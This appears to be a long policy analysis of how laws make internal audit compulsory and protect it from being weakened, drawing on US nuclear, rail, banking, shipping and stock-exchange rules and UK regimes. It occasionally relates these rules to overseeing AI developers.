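When the owner reports that the work is done, the auditors have to decide how much to check. The Institute requires them to ask about progress, track the status of each action and carry out follow-up assessments according to risk, so they may take an owner's word on minor matters. For a high-graded finding, they should repeat both kinds of test. They could try to start a new use without a completed test, which should now be impossible, and then examine cases that began after the change. With 400 new uses in half a year, or about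 15 a week, collecting another 60 cases would take four weeks, so closing the finding on the day the software changes would be too early.

When a finding stays open past its due date, the auditors must obtain and record an explanation. The chief audit executive judges whether senior management, by its delay, has accepted more risk than the company is supposed to tolerate. If so, the chief audit executive raises the matter with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. The auditors' part ends there, because the Institute does not make the chief audit executive responsible for resolving the risk, and the board may decide to accept it.

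Escalation fails most easily when a finding's due date keeps moving, because the finding never becomes overdue. An owner might ask for six more weeks because of a launch, then another quarter because of a reorganisation, and the tracking system would still show the finding as on schedule. One remedy is to show directors the original due date next to the current one.

### Fixed cycles in law

So far the auditors have set their own timetable, subject to the board's approval. Some laws, such as shipping rules, also require a cycle of audits, but they differ in how much of the timetable they fix.

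Criterion XVIII of Appendix B, the US nuclear rule, specifies very little about how an audit runs. The NRC's *Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations Part 50 Appendix B* (2018), a letter about how to interpret the criterion, quotes its requirement for "planned and periodic audits". The audits must cover all aspects of the quality assurance programme and determine whether it is effective, and the auditors must follow written procedures or checklists. The criterion sets no specific interval between audits, so a plant can audit an area with problems more often than others, but an inspector needs another source, such as the plant's own plan, to show that an audit is late. A parallel rule for the storage of spent fuel, the NRC's *§ 72.176 Audits*, also covers what happens after an audit. Managers responsible for the area must review the results, and the company must follow up where needed,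 including by auditing deficient areas again.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has set intervals for other checks. To reduce the burden on reactor operators, it changed how often they must review their security programmes, but let them keep the old requirements (Federal Register, 1999). The quality rules may also loosen. Power Magazine reported that the NRC proposed a large package of changes on 1 July 2026, and the NRC says the package would let operators opt for a new quality assurance standard. The proposal was not yet final in late October, when a different rule became the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

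US rail transit agencies, which run metros and light rail, have a much tighter cycle. Each state with such a system must have an oversight agency that is legally and financially independent of the operators, though small systems can get a waiver. The Federal Transit Administration's *49 CFR part 674 Changes* (2024) sets out what the overseer must require of an operator's internal safety reviews:

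- the operator must review how it carries out every element of its safety plan within three years;
- it must notify the overseer at least 30 days before each review and hand over any checklists it will use;
- it must report every year on its reviews, their findings and the progress of corrective actions.

The overseer also conducts its own audit of the operator's compliance at least once every three years, or continuously over that period.

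The rail rule is strictest about fixes. If an internal review finds that the operator is not complying, the overseer must require a corrective action plan that states the actions, the schedule and the individuals responsible. The operator generally needs the overseer's approval before carrying out the plan, except in an emergency, and the overseer may check progress through unannounced inspections. This makes it difficult to leave a finding unresolved, but it also gives the operator's reviewers a reason to understate a violation, because a formal finding brings in the state. The minimum requirements for the reviews do not cover who may conduct them, so they protect less against understatement than the nuclear rule, which bars people from auditing areas for which they are directly responsible.

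A fixed cycle ensures that every subject is eventually audited, but it takes time away from subjects that the auditors consider more dangerous. The Institute of Internal Auditors acknowledges this conflict and suggests that chief audit executives limit compulsory audits to the minimum scope the law requires. That is sensible advice for an understaffed audit team, but it means that a rule that sets only an interval may produce audits that are on time but examine very little. The rail rule partly guards against this by requiring operators to check that each element of the safety plan is working as intended, which takes more than confirming that the paperwork exists.

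## When a regulator can make internal audit compulsory

The US nuclear and rail regulators can demand audits because Congress gave them power over how operators run a plant or a metro. Without such power, a regulator can only recommend audits. Authorities have made internal audit, or something close to it, compulsory in four main ways: a rule for a class of companies, a certificate, a stock exchange listing rule and an order against one company. The table compares five cases, two of which are rules for a class of companies.

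| | Who must comply | What they must have | How they prove it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank standards | National banks with average assets of at least $50 billion | An internal audit unit overseen by the board's audit committee | A yearly independent assessment, and government examinations | A compliance plan, then an order and penalties |
| EU Solvency II directive | All but the smallest insurers | An effective internal audit function, independent of operations | Evidence before authorisation, then regular reports | A higher capital requirement, or loss of authorisation |
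| International Safety Management Code | Operators of passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages | Internal safety audits at least every 12 months | A yearly outside check of the company | Loss of certificates, or ships held in port |
| New York Stock Exchange rule | Most companies listed on the exchange | An internal audit function, which they may outsource | The chief executive's certification | A public reprimand, suspension or delisting |
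| Princess Cruise Lines probation | One convicted company and its parent group | An independent internal investigation office | Reports from a court-appointed monitor | Further fines and conditions |

### Rules for banks and insurers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. After the 2008 financial crisis it began telling large banks informally what it expected of their risk management, and in 2014 it turned these expectations into written "heightened standards", known as Appendix D. It could do so because section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which Congress added in 1991, directs bank regulators to set standards for several internal systems, including internal audit.

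A bank comes under Appendix D when its total assets average at least $50 billion over four quarters, based on reports it already files. This leaves little room for dispute, because nobody has to prove that the bank is dangerous. The OCC can also apply the standards to a smaller bank if it considers the bank's operations highly complex. A bank that grows past the threshold has 18 months to comply. That would be slow for AI, because at the current pace a developer could release about five major models in that time.

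The OCC places the chief audit executive one level below the chief executive and bars anyone who runs a business unit from overseeing internal audit. The audit committee approves the chief audit executive's appointment, removal and pay, a stricter rule on pay than the one in the Institute of Internal Auditors' Standards. Internal audit must keep a complete inventory of the bank's material activities and enough staff to do its work.

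Each year, someone independent must assess the bank's risk framework and conclude whether the bank meets the standards. Internal audit may do this assessment even though the standards also apply to it, so the OCC's examiners are an important second check.

If a bank falls short, the OCC can notify it, request a compliance plan, issue an order and then enforce the order, as described in the OCC's *Safety and Soundness Standards* (2023). Under section 39, the OCC must request a plan if a bank breaches a standard set by regulation, but it may choose whether to request one under Appendix D, which is a set of guidelines. Even so, in October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million over weak risk management and controls, and its accompanying order cited failures to meet Appendix D.

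Article 47 of the Solvency II directive, the main EU law on supervising insurers, is much shorter. It requires an insurer to have an effective internal audit function that is objective, independent of operations and able to evaluate the whole system of governance. The auditors report their findings to the board, which must decide what to do about each one and make sure it is done, although the directors can still choose a weak remedy.

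Before an insurer receives permission to do business, it must show that it can meet the directive's governance rules. Afterwards it reports regularly on its governance, and the supervisor reviews it. In a serious case the supervisor can withdraw the permission. A more practical tool is to make the insurer hold extra capital, which the supervisor can do if the insurer's governance departs significantly from the rules and other measures are unlikely to fix it in time. The insurer can stay in business, but the requirement costs it money for as long as the defect lasts. AI developers have no comparable capital requirement, so their regulator would have to find some other way to impose a continuing cost.

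### Certificates for ships

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed the company's management as well as the crew. The disaster helped persuade the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, to adopt the International Safety Management Code in 1993. The Code became compulsory in stages from 1998 under the main treaty on safety at sea.

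A company that operates a ship must write a safety management system and audit it, on board and ashore, at least every 12 months. In exceptional circumstances, the audit can be up to three months late. The auditors must be independent of the area they audit unless the company's size and nature make this impracticable. This exception helps small operators, but it removes the independence requirement where colleagues are most likely to know each other well.

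To operate legally, the company needs a Document of Compliance and each of its ships needs a Safety Management Certificate. Both last up to five years. The country whose flag the ship flies, or an organisation acting for it, checks the company every year and each ship at least once between renewals. An inspector can ask for the internal audit reports and check whether the company corrected the problems recorded in them.

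If the company loses its document, all the ships that depend on it should lose their certificates too, so a failure in the head office can stop an entire fleet, including ships in perfect condition. The country that issued the papers shares enforcement with foreign port inspectors, who can detain a ship that lacks valid papers or shows serious failures in its safety management.

The checking is not fully independent. Flag states often delegate it to classification societies, private bodies that set technical standards for ships and that shipowners choose and pay. An owner who dislikes a strict flag state can also register a ship in another country. Port inspections limit the benefit of switching, since the ship still has to call at the same ports.

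### Stock exchange rules

Section 303A.07(c) of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) manual requires a listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. The company may outsource the function, but not to the firm that audits its accounts.

The exchange relies mainly on companies to report their own breaches. The chief executive certifies compliance every year and must also report problems as they arise. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, oversees the exchanges and decides on most changes to their rules. The exchange proposed that chief executives report any known breach of its governance rules in writing, not only material ones, and the SEC (2009) published the proposal for comment.

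Nasdaq, the NYSE's main competitor, tried to introduce a similar duty in February 2013. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2013), companies already on Nasdaq would have had until the end of that year to comply, and those that joined after June would have needed an internal audit function before listing. Small companies would not have been exempt. Nasdaq had not asked for comments before filing, and it told the SEC that the rule would place no unnecessary burden on competition.

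The companies disagreed. Davis Polk's *Nasdaq's Internal Audit Proposal Criticized* (2013) reported that most of the early letters came from finance chiefs of Nasdaq companies who complained about the cost, and that several wanted an exemption based on market value. They also argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, already required them to maintain effective controls. Nasdaq withdrew the proposal on 7 May and promised a revised version, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2013). More than 13 years later, it still has no such rule.

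The cost complaint was reasonable for a company with forty employees and no revenue, and a size threshold like the one for banks would have addressed much of it. But Nasdaq also had a conflict of interest, because it earns fees from the companies it would have to discipline, and those companies could move to another exchange.

The same competition has since put pressure on the NYSE rule. In August 2013, three months after Nasdaq withdrew, the SEC let the NYSE give newly public companies a year to set up internal audit, as Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013) describes. In August 2026 the NYSE proposed to extend this period to five years. According to Dunshee's *IPOs* (2026), the NYSE argues that new companies are busy with other duties, that other laws protect investors in the meantime, and that Nasdaq has no such requirement.

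CFO Brew's *NYSE proposal to push back internal audit timeline draws auditor opposition* found most practitioners unconvinced by the proposal. In its *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026), the auditors' professional body asked for at least another 30 days to respond. The SEC had 45 days from publication to decide, or up to 90 if it extended that deadline, according to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026). It can take longer if it opens formal proceedings.

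These rules could soon matter for AI. In June, Anthropic (2026) submitted a draft registration for a public share offering. If it lists on the NYSE, it will eventually need an internal audit function, but under the five-year proposal it could release about 16 major models first. If it lists on Nasdaq, the exchange will not require one. The NYSE's argument that other laws fill the gap is weaker for AI safety, because the Sarbanes-Oxley checks concern financial reporting and would not reveal that a company had tested the wrong version of a model for biological risks.

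### An order against one company

A court or regulator can also impose a duty on a single company that has broken the law. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines, part of the Carnival group, agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies involving illegally dumping oily waste at sea and trying to conceal it. It paid $40 million, and the court put it on probation for five years. Outside auditors and a court-appointed monitor checked Carnival's other cruise lines as well.

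Carnival was supposed to maintain an internal investigation office independent of management. Such an office has a narrower job than internal audit but needs much the same protection. In January 2022 Princess pleaded guilty to violating its probation because the group had failed to maintain an independent office. The US Justice Department said that management had kept the investigators from deciding the scope of their work, and had influenced and delayed their drafts. The monitor could see the problem, which an organisation chart might not have shown, because it had access to the company for years.

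The penalty for this violation was $1 million, which is small for a group of Carnival's size, although Princess had already paid $20 million for earlier violations. The main weakness of an order is that it comes after the harm and usually expires. Probation for a company convicted of a felony in the US lasts at most five years. Agencies can negotiate longer orders, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Facebook in 2019, but they still need a violation first.

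### Five conditions for a mandate

To make internal audit compulsory in practice, these cases suggest that a regulator needs:

- legal authority over how the company organises itself, and not only over its product;
- a permission that the regulator can withhold or withdraw;
- a standard that an auditor can test against;
- staff who are able to judge the audit function;
- a sanction that the regulator would really use.

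Authority over the organisation is the easiest to overlook. A regulator that may only set limits on a product can demand another test of it, but usually cannot decide who hires the person checking the test. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, ordered California's electricity grid operator to replace its board, but in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission's power over practices affecting electricity rates did not extend to choosing the board.

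A regulator can sometimes use its authority over a product to impose requirements on the organisations behind it. The FDA, for example, requires laboratories to have a quality assurance unit when they conduct safety studies that support a drug application. A laboratory could operate without one, but its studies would be much less useful to its customers.

A regulator has less power over companies that do not need its permission, as a programme for Wall Street's investment banks shows. From 2004 the SEC supervised the parent companies of five large investment banks, which agreed partly because they could then use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The banks had to maintain internal risk controls and have them reviewed, but they could leave the programme. By late September 2008 one of the five had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves and the other two had become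 bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then ended the programme and said that its voluntary basis had been a fundamental flaw. Compulsory supervision might not have saved these banks, since banks that the Federal Reserve already supervised also got into trouble, but it would have given the SEC more power to insist on changes.

The programme also had too few qualified people. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the SEC had assigned seven staff to examine parent companies with combined assets of more than $4 trillion. A team that small can check that an audit report exists but can hardly repeat the auditors' tests. An AI regulator would also have to compete with developers and their audit teams for the same few specialists.

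The NYSE rule sets no minimum for staff, skills or the number of audits, so a company with a tiny audit team could truthfully certify compliance. The shipping code partly avoids this problem by making each company write down its safety procedures, which gives auditors something definite to check. But a company could write easy procedures, so someone outside the company has to approve them. The same would apply to an AI developer's safety framework.

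Finally, a regulator has to be willing to use its sanction. Delisting a company over a weak audit team would mainly hurt its shareholders, the people the rule is meant to protect, so the threat is not very credible. The Federal Reserve used a better sanction against Wells Fargo, a large US bank that had opened accounts without customers' consent. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its governance and risk management. The bank stayed open, but the cap remained until June 2025. Such a cap gives a growing company a strong reason to fix its controls, and the regulator can keep it in place without causing a crisis.

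### Legal limits on agencies

Even a regulator that meets these conditions may do only what a statute allows, and US courts have been wary of letting agencies infer power over corporate governance from general statutory wording. The leading case is *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1990. The SEC had barred stock exchanges from listing companies that took certain steps to reduce existing shareholders' voting rights, relying on its general power to amend exchange rules to further the purposes of the securities laws.

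The court struck the rule down. It held that Congress had given the SEC power over matters such as disclosure and how companies ask shareholders for votes, but not over how companies divide voting power, which state law traditionally governs. The court reasoned that if the SEC could control voting rights through listing standards, it could create a whole federal company law the same way.

The ruling still allows Congress to authorize federal regulation of internal governance. In 2002 Congress explicitly directed the SEC to make exchanges require independent audit committees, and the SEC did so. Section 39 gives bank regulators similarly clear authority over internal audit. A legislator who wants internal audit at AI companies should therefore name it in the statute rather than leave an agency to derive it from a general duty to promote safety.

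Clear statutory wording has become more important since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. They now decide for themselves what such a statute means, although they may still find the agency's view persuasive. The Court also recognised that Congress can leave choices to an agency, for example by authorising it to set "reasonable" or "appropriate" requirements. A statute could therefore require an independent audit function and let the regulator decide how large it must be.

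An agency must also give good reasons for its choices. Congress expressly authorised the SEC to make it easier for shareholders to nominate directors, but a court threw out the SEC's rule in 2011 because the agency had not properly assessed its economic effects. To withstand a similar challenge, a regulator that requires internal audit would need evidence on costs and benefits, and an answer to small companies that say they cannot afford it. The duty to give reasons also applies when an agency repeals a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained the change.

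Finally, a condition must relate to the purpose of the permission. In one English planning case, an authority allowed a company to store rubber in two old aircraft hangars on condition that it later demolish them. In 1980 the House of Lords held the condition invalid because it did not fairly relate to the change of use the company had requested. EU law has a related test of proportionality, under which a measure must suit its aim and go no further than necessary.

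US courts apply comparable limits to listing rules. In December 2024 a federal appeals court voted nine to eight to overturn the SEC's approval of a Nasdaq rule on board diversity. The rule required companies to disclose the diversity of their boards and to explain why if they fell short of a target. The majority held that the SEC had not shown that the rule was sufficiently connected to the purposes of the securities laws. An internal audit rule is more obviously connected to those purposes, and Nasdaq's 2013 filing justified its proposal partly as a way to prevent fraud. It would be harder to use a securities law to make auditors look for biological risks, unless those risks also threatened investors.

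### The retreat from the US bank standards

The OCC has clear authority, bank charters it can act against, a detailed standard, experienced examiners and a record of large fines. Yet in December 2025 it proposed to exempt most of the banks now covered by Appendix D. The change would raise the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion and cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 2025). The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex operations, but said it would do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

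The OCC argues that the standards are extremely prescriptive, that they take up directors' time and that smaller banks could manage risk better in their own way. It also wants examiners to spend less time on processes and more on risks that could cause serious financial losses. This has some merit, since a bank can have excellent audit paperwork and still make disastrous loans. But an examiner who looks at processes may find a problem, such as the auditors having lost half their staff, years before any loss.

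A separate rule makes it harder for examiners to pursue such problems at banks of every size. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) dates the rule to 27 August, effective 2 November. A "matter requiring attention" is a formal criticism that a bank has to address. Under the rule, examiners may issue one only if the bank has actually violated a banking law or regulation, or if an imprudent practice has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund.

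An understaffed audit team may not meet this test, and a bank could argue that breaching Appendix D is not a violation because its standards are only guidelines. The examiner could still make an informal "supervisory observation", but the OCC explains in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that the bank does not have to present it to its board. For AI, a similar test of expected harm would be very hard to meet, because nobody has good statistics on how often a weak safety control leads to a catastrophe.

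The higher threshold does not appear to be final yet, as the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) included no final version by 2 December. The agency has moved faster on some related standards. On 31 March, the OCC (2026) rescinded its guidelines on how large banks should plan their recovery from severe stress. Its December proposal also asks whether to rescind Appendix D altogether.

The 30 banks that would leave Appendix D would still be subject to the basic standards for all national banks, the *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Standards for Safety and Soundness* (2023). These call for an internal audit system suited to the bank's size and activities, with adequate independence and qualified staff. They do not specify the chief audit executive's rank or give the audit committee control over the executive's pay and dismissal.

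## How the law stops a company from abolishing or weakening the function

The bank standards that the OCC may rescind describe a sound audit function, but a bank does not need the OCC's permission to change its own. US nuclear operators often need the NRC's permission because they are subject to change control, which bars a company from weakening an approved arrangement until it has told the regulator or obtained its agreement.

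Suppose a company that runs a nuclear plant has ten quality auditors, who report to a vice-president at head office and audit every area of the plant at least once every two years. To save money, the company wants to put the auditors under the plant manager, cut the team to six and audit each area every three years. A law that only required an audit team would not prevent these changes, because the company would still have one.

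### Change control at US nuclear plants

10 CFR 50.54(a), a condition of reactor operating licences, governs changes to a company's quality assurance programme. To get a licence, the company describes the programme in its safety analysis report, which explains why the plant is safe to run. Once the NRC accepts the description, the promises in it become commitments. The company can later change the programme without the NRC's approval, unless the change reduces a commitment.

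The NRC added this rule in January 1983, more than 12 years after Appendix B first required quality staff to have enough independence. Despite that requirement, some operators had changed their programmes without telling the agency, and a few of the programmes no longer complied with the regulations.

An operator that wants to make a change goes through these steps:

1. It compares the change with the description that the NRC last accepted and decides whether the change reduces a commitment.
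2. If not, it makes the change and reports it in the next periodic update of the safety analysis report.
3. If so, it sends the NRC the affected pages, with a letter that gives the reason and explains why the programme would still satisfy Appendix B.
4. It then waits until the NRC accepts the change by letter or 60 days have passed, whichever comes first.

An operator that goes ahead without approval breaches its licence. The NRC can cite the operator for a violation, fine it or order it to correct the breach, and in a serious case can suspend the licence.

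The 60-day limit protects operators from a slow regulator, but it also means a harmful change can be approved by default if an overworked regulator doesn't respond in time.

In the example, the longer audit interval would need approval if the description promises an audit every two years. It is less certain that the staff cut from ten auditors to six would need approval. If the description gives a number of auditors, the cut is a reduction, but if it promises only "sufficient" staff, the company can argue that six is sufficient. The rule protects what the operator wrote down, so a vague description gives the auditors less protection.

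Moving the auditors under the plant manager is a reorganisation, which does not count as a reduction if the quality staff keep the "requisite authority and organizational freedom", including enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999) adds that separating those who do the work from those who verify it is particularly important in auditing, inspection and procurement.

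The company would struggle to meet this test, because a plant manager is usually under pressure to get the reactor running again on time. However, the company applies the test first, and if it decides that the auditors will still be free enough, it can move them and report the move later. The NRC may disagree when it reads the update, but by then the auditors could have worked for the plant manager for a year or more.

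### The industry's petition for a looser test

In June 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, asked the NRC to relax the rule. Norry (1995), in *Petition for Rulemaking (PRM-50-62) by the Nuclear Energy Institute*, passed the request to the agency's research office for review. The institute complained of long arguments over whether changes such as a new organisation chart or a slightly different audit frequency counted as reductions. It put the cost to the industry at more than $1 million a year, which is only about $10,000 for each reactor then running. Its better argument was that operators sometimes put off real improvements to avoid arguing about them with the NRC.

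The institute proposed using the test that operators already applied to changes to the plant. Operators would need approval only if a change altered the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the licence, or raised an "unreviewed safety question". A change raised such a question if it made an accident more likely or more serious, made a new type of accident possible, or reduced a margin of safety. The institute thought it odd that an operator could sometimes replace equipment more easily than it could revise an audit schedule.

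The NRC's staff rejected this test. Travers (1998) explained in *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute* that engineers can work out how a change to hardware affects the availability of safety equipment, but nobody could do the same for a change in training or in who is responsible for what. The staff doubted that anyone could develop a method for this. The institute's test would therefore have let an operator make its inspectors less independent without asking the NRC, because nobody could have shown that any particular accident had become more likely.

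This objection applies to any rule that lets a company weaken its internal oversight unless someone can show that the change is dangerous. When a company loses auditors one at a time, a single loss rarely causes a measurable increase in risk. The OCC's new harm test for formal criticism of banks has much the same problem.

The staff agreed with the institute that the existing rule was too strict about trivial changes. The institute and plant operators sent 11 of the 17 public comment letters and supported the petition, while six private citizens, two of whom worked in the nuclear field, opposed it. Some opponents feared that operators would use the looser rule to cut safety jobs.

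The NRC settled on a compromise in 1999. It kept the existing test but listed six changes that an operator can make without prior approval:

- adopting a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved;
- using an exception that the NRC has already approved in a safety evaluation, if the reasons for it also apply to the operator's plant;
- replacing specific job titles with generic ones that make the job's function clear;
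- replacing a detailed organisation chart with a generic chart or a written description;
- deleting text that repeats standards or guidance the operator has already committed to follow;
- reorganising, if the quality staff keep their authority and independence.

The drawback of allowing generic titles and charts is that operators can make their descriptions vaguer. A later NRC rule for companies that package and transport radioactive material, *Changes to quality assurance program*, allows them only if people's functions and reporting lines don't substantively change. It also has no 60-day limit, so a company that wants to reduce a commitment must wait for the NRC to answer. The waste repository rule mentioned earlier has no such limit either. It applies the test to the US Department of Energy, which must report its other changes to the NRC every 24 months.

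The NRC had planned a second option that would have given operators more freedom to change their programmes if they tracked how well the programmes worked. It dropped this plan after a workshop in June 2000, according to the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (2000). Participants said the 1999 rule had already removed much of the burden, and the institute withdrew the rest of its petition. Most of the industry's irritation seems to have come from having to ask about harmless changes, which the NRC could allow without giving up control over harmful ones.

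### What the current nuclear overhaul changes

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations. The NRC has so far kept the reduction test and has copied it into Part 53, an alternative set of rules for future plants that took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026). eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* contains the same six permitted changes, test for reorganisations and 60-day limit. While a plant is under construction, the company has 90 days to report changes that do not reduce a commitment.

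Part 53 protects a plant's emergency plan more strongly than its quality programme. An operator that wants to make its emergency plan less effective has to apply for a licence amendment, and it cannot treat the lack of a reply from the NRC as approval. Even if the operator believes a change is harmless, it must keep an analysis that demonstrates this and report the change within 30 days. A regulator could protect an audit team in the same way by requiring the company to show in advance that a reorganisation would leave the auditors as effective as before.

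The NRC's package of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes an optional new quality standard, Appendix T. It would require people who independently assess the quality programme to have enough authority and freedom from their management, as well as technical knowledge of what they assess. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) lists the conditions for using Appendix T, including that the plant repeats an earlier design without changes to its safety equipment.

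The proposal is stricter than the current rule about changes. A new paragraph, 50.54(a)(5), would require a plant that uses Appendix T to get approval before changing its documented quality system. In its explanation, the NRC mentions no exception for changes that don't reduce the plant's commitments. This would bring back the complaints of 1995. The NRC has asked for comments on the process, so the final version may be looser. Plants that stay with Appendix B would keep the existing test.

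The same proposal would let operators use numerical estimates of accident risk to show that a change to the plant does not need approval. Among other conditions, the change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to the estimated frequency of core damage. If the NRC had granted the 1995 petition in full, operators might now be using this kind of calculation to show that changes to their auditing do not need approval. Nobody knows how much removing an auditor adds to the risk of core damage, and an operator could easily estimate the increase as zero.

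The reduction test may not last. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the NRC wants to remove outdated requirements for existing plants as well as new ones. The public could comment on the proposal until 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

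### Licence Condition 36 in the UK

The UK's nuclear inspectors introduced Licence Condition 36 around 2000, after criticising staff cuts and heavy reliance on contractors at nuclear sites. It requires a site's operator to maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation, and to control any change to its organisational structure or resources that may affect safety. It differs from the US rule mainly in that it explicitly mentions resources.

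Operators commonly record the posts and skills they need for safety in a document called the nuclear baseline. If the company in the example ran a British plant, it would compare its plan with this baseline, then grade the plan by the harm it could do if misjudged or carried out badly. If the grade were high, the company would have to write a justification and, where its procedures require, send it to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The cut from ten auditors to six would go through this process even if the company had never promised the regulator a particular number.

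The ONR can order a company to halt a change, even a reorganisation already under way, and the company may not resume it without the ONR's consent. The ONR can therefore intervene if the effects turn out to be worse than the company predicted. Breaching a licence condition is a criminal offence, and the ONR can prosecute.

The system depends on the company grading its changes honestly, because a company that grades the loss of four auditors as minor may not have to send the ONR anything. It could also lose one auditor at a time and treat each departure as too small to matter, so inspectors have to look at the combined effect of small changes as well as the paperwork for each one.

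British operators also keep internal regulators, teams that inspect the company's own sites and can take concerns above the site managers. EDF, which runs the UK's operating nuclear power stations, calls its team Independent Nuclear Assurance. No licence condition explicitly requires such a team, but the ONR regards one as good practice. If an operator includes the team in its baseline, Condition 36 requires the operator to justify any cuts to the team.

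### Protecting the head of the function

Change control covers changes to the organisation, but managers can also put pressure on the person who leads the team. The strongest protection for individuals in a technology company is in the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order against Facebook (now Meta), which took effect in April 2020. The company agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged privacy violations and to accept new controls for 20 years.

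Under the order, compliance officers run Facebook's privacy programme. A committee of independent directors must approve their appointment, and only that committee can remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, cannot dismiss one on his own. If the company dismissed an officer without the committee's approval, it would violate the order, and the government could seek penalties in court. Compliance officers belong to the second line in the three lines model, but the same method would work just as well for a chief audit executive.

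The order also protects the committee. An independent nominating committee chooses its members, and removing one takes a supermajority vote. These rules matter because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, and a rule that only the board may dismiss an officer gives the officer little protection if one person can replace the board.

This protection did not guarantee that Meta's privacy programme would be good. In May 2023 the FTC said that an outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme, and proposed adding stricter terms to the order. One would have stopped Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied with the order. Meta went to court to block the changes, which would not have weakened the rule on removing compliance officers.

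Bank rules, including the OCC's Appendix D, usually rely on the board as well. EU banking law, as revised in 2024, requires the board in its supervisory role to approve the removal of the head of an internal control function, including internal audit. EU guidelines add that large banks should promptly tell their supervisor about a removal and the main reasons for it. The supervisor cannot veto the decision, but a board may hesitate to dismiss an auditor over a harsh report if it has to explain the dismissal to a supervisor who would want to read that report.

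These rules help little if the head of audit resigns under pressure. A manager who cannot dismiss them can still leave them out of meetings, delay their requests or make clear that they have no future at the company. Their resignation then looks voluntary because the company has not formally removed them.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, makes the head of internal audit a regulated post. To appoint someone, a bank must apply to the regulators with a statement of the candidate's responsibilities, and the candidate generally may not start until the regulators approve them as fit for the job. If someone does the job without approval, the regulators can penalise both that person and the bank. When the head of audit leaves, the bank must notify the regulators, and must give details if it dismissed the person or suspects misconduct.

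A bank cannot leave the job of head of audit to an unqualified or pliant deputy, except as temporary cover. But it does not need the regulators' permission to remove a head of audit they have approved. In this respect the regime is weaker than the Facebook order, which at least takes that decision away from management.

The regime has another protection that is probably more useful. A bank must make one senior manager, normally a non-executive director, responsible for safeguarding the independence of internal audit. If that independence fails, the regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to protect it. The regulators have shown they will pursue senior people who interfere with internal checks. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a colleague.

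Strong protection for the head of audit can benefit an incompetent or captured auditor as much as a good one, so the law should make removal difficult but possible. Requiring a vote of independent directors and a written explanation to the regulator seems a reasonable balance. A regulator's veto would protect the auditor more, but it would also make the regulator partly responsible for keeping a bad one.

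### Staff, budget and access

It is easy to spot when a company has abolished its audit team, but whether the team has enough people is a matter of opinion. The US nuclear regulation 10 CFR 50.54 requires a plant with a single running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift, which an inspector can check by counting, but it sets no minimum number of auditors.

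Most laws require "adequate" or "sufficient" resources rather than a fixed amount, because the need for audits varies with the size and condition of the company. If the regulator has to prove that the resources are inadequate, the company can usually give a plausible reason for each cut. Condition 36 helps by making the company justify a significant cut before it happens. The company may be unable to explain, for example, how six auditors can do the work of ten.

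Restricting access can do more damage than cutting jobs. In the earlier example, a team of 12 loses three people and its direct access to the logs. Suppose each auditor has 200 working days a year for audits, the full team has just enough time to audit every subject on its list once a year, and losing access doubles the time each audit takes.

| Change | Audit days needed | Audit days available each year | Time to cover the list |
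|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 2,400 | 12 months |
| Three auditors leave | 2,400 | 1,800 | 16 months |
| Each audit takes twice as long | 4,800 | 2,400 | 24 months |
| Both | 4,800 | 1,800 | 32 months |

A regulator that looked only at headcount would miss the larger of these problems. Better measures would be how long the auditors take to cover the high-risk subjects and how many days they wait for records. Managers can manipulate these figures too, for example by encouraging short, superficial audits, but they would find it harder to hide a severe shortage.

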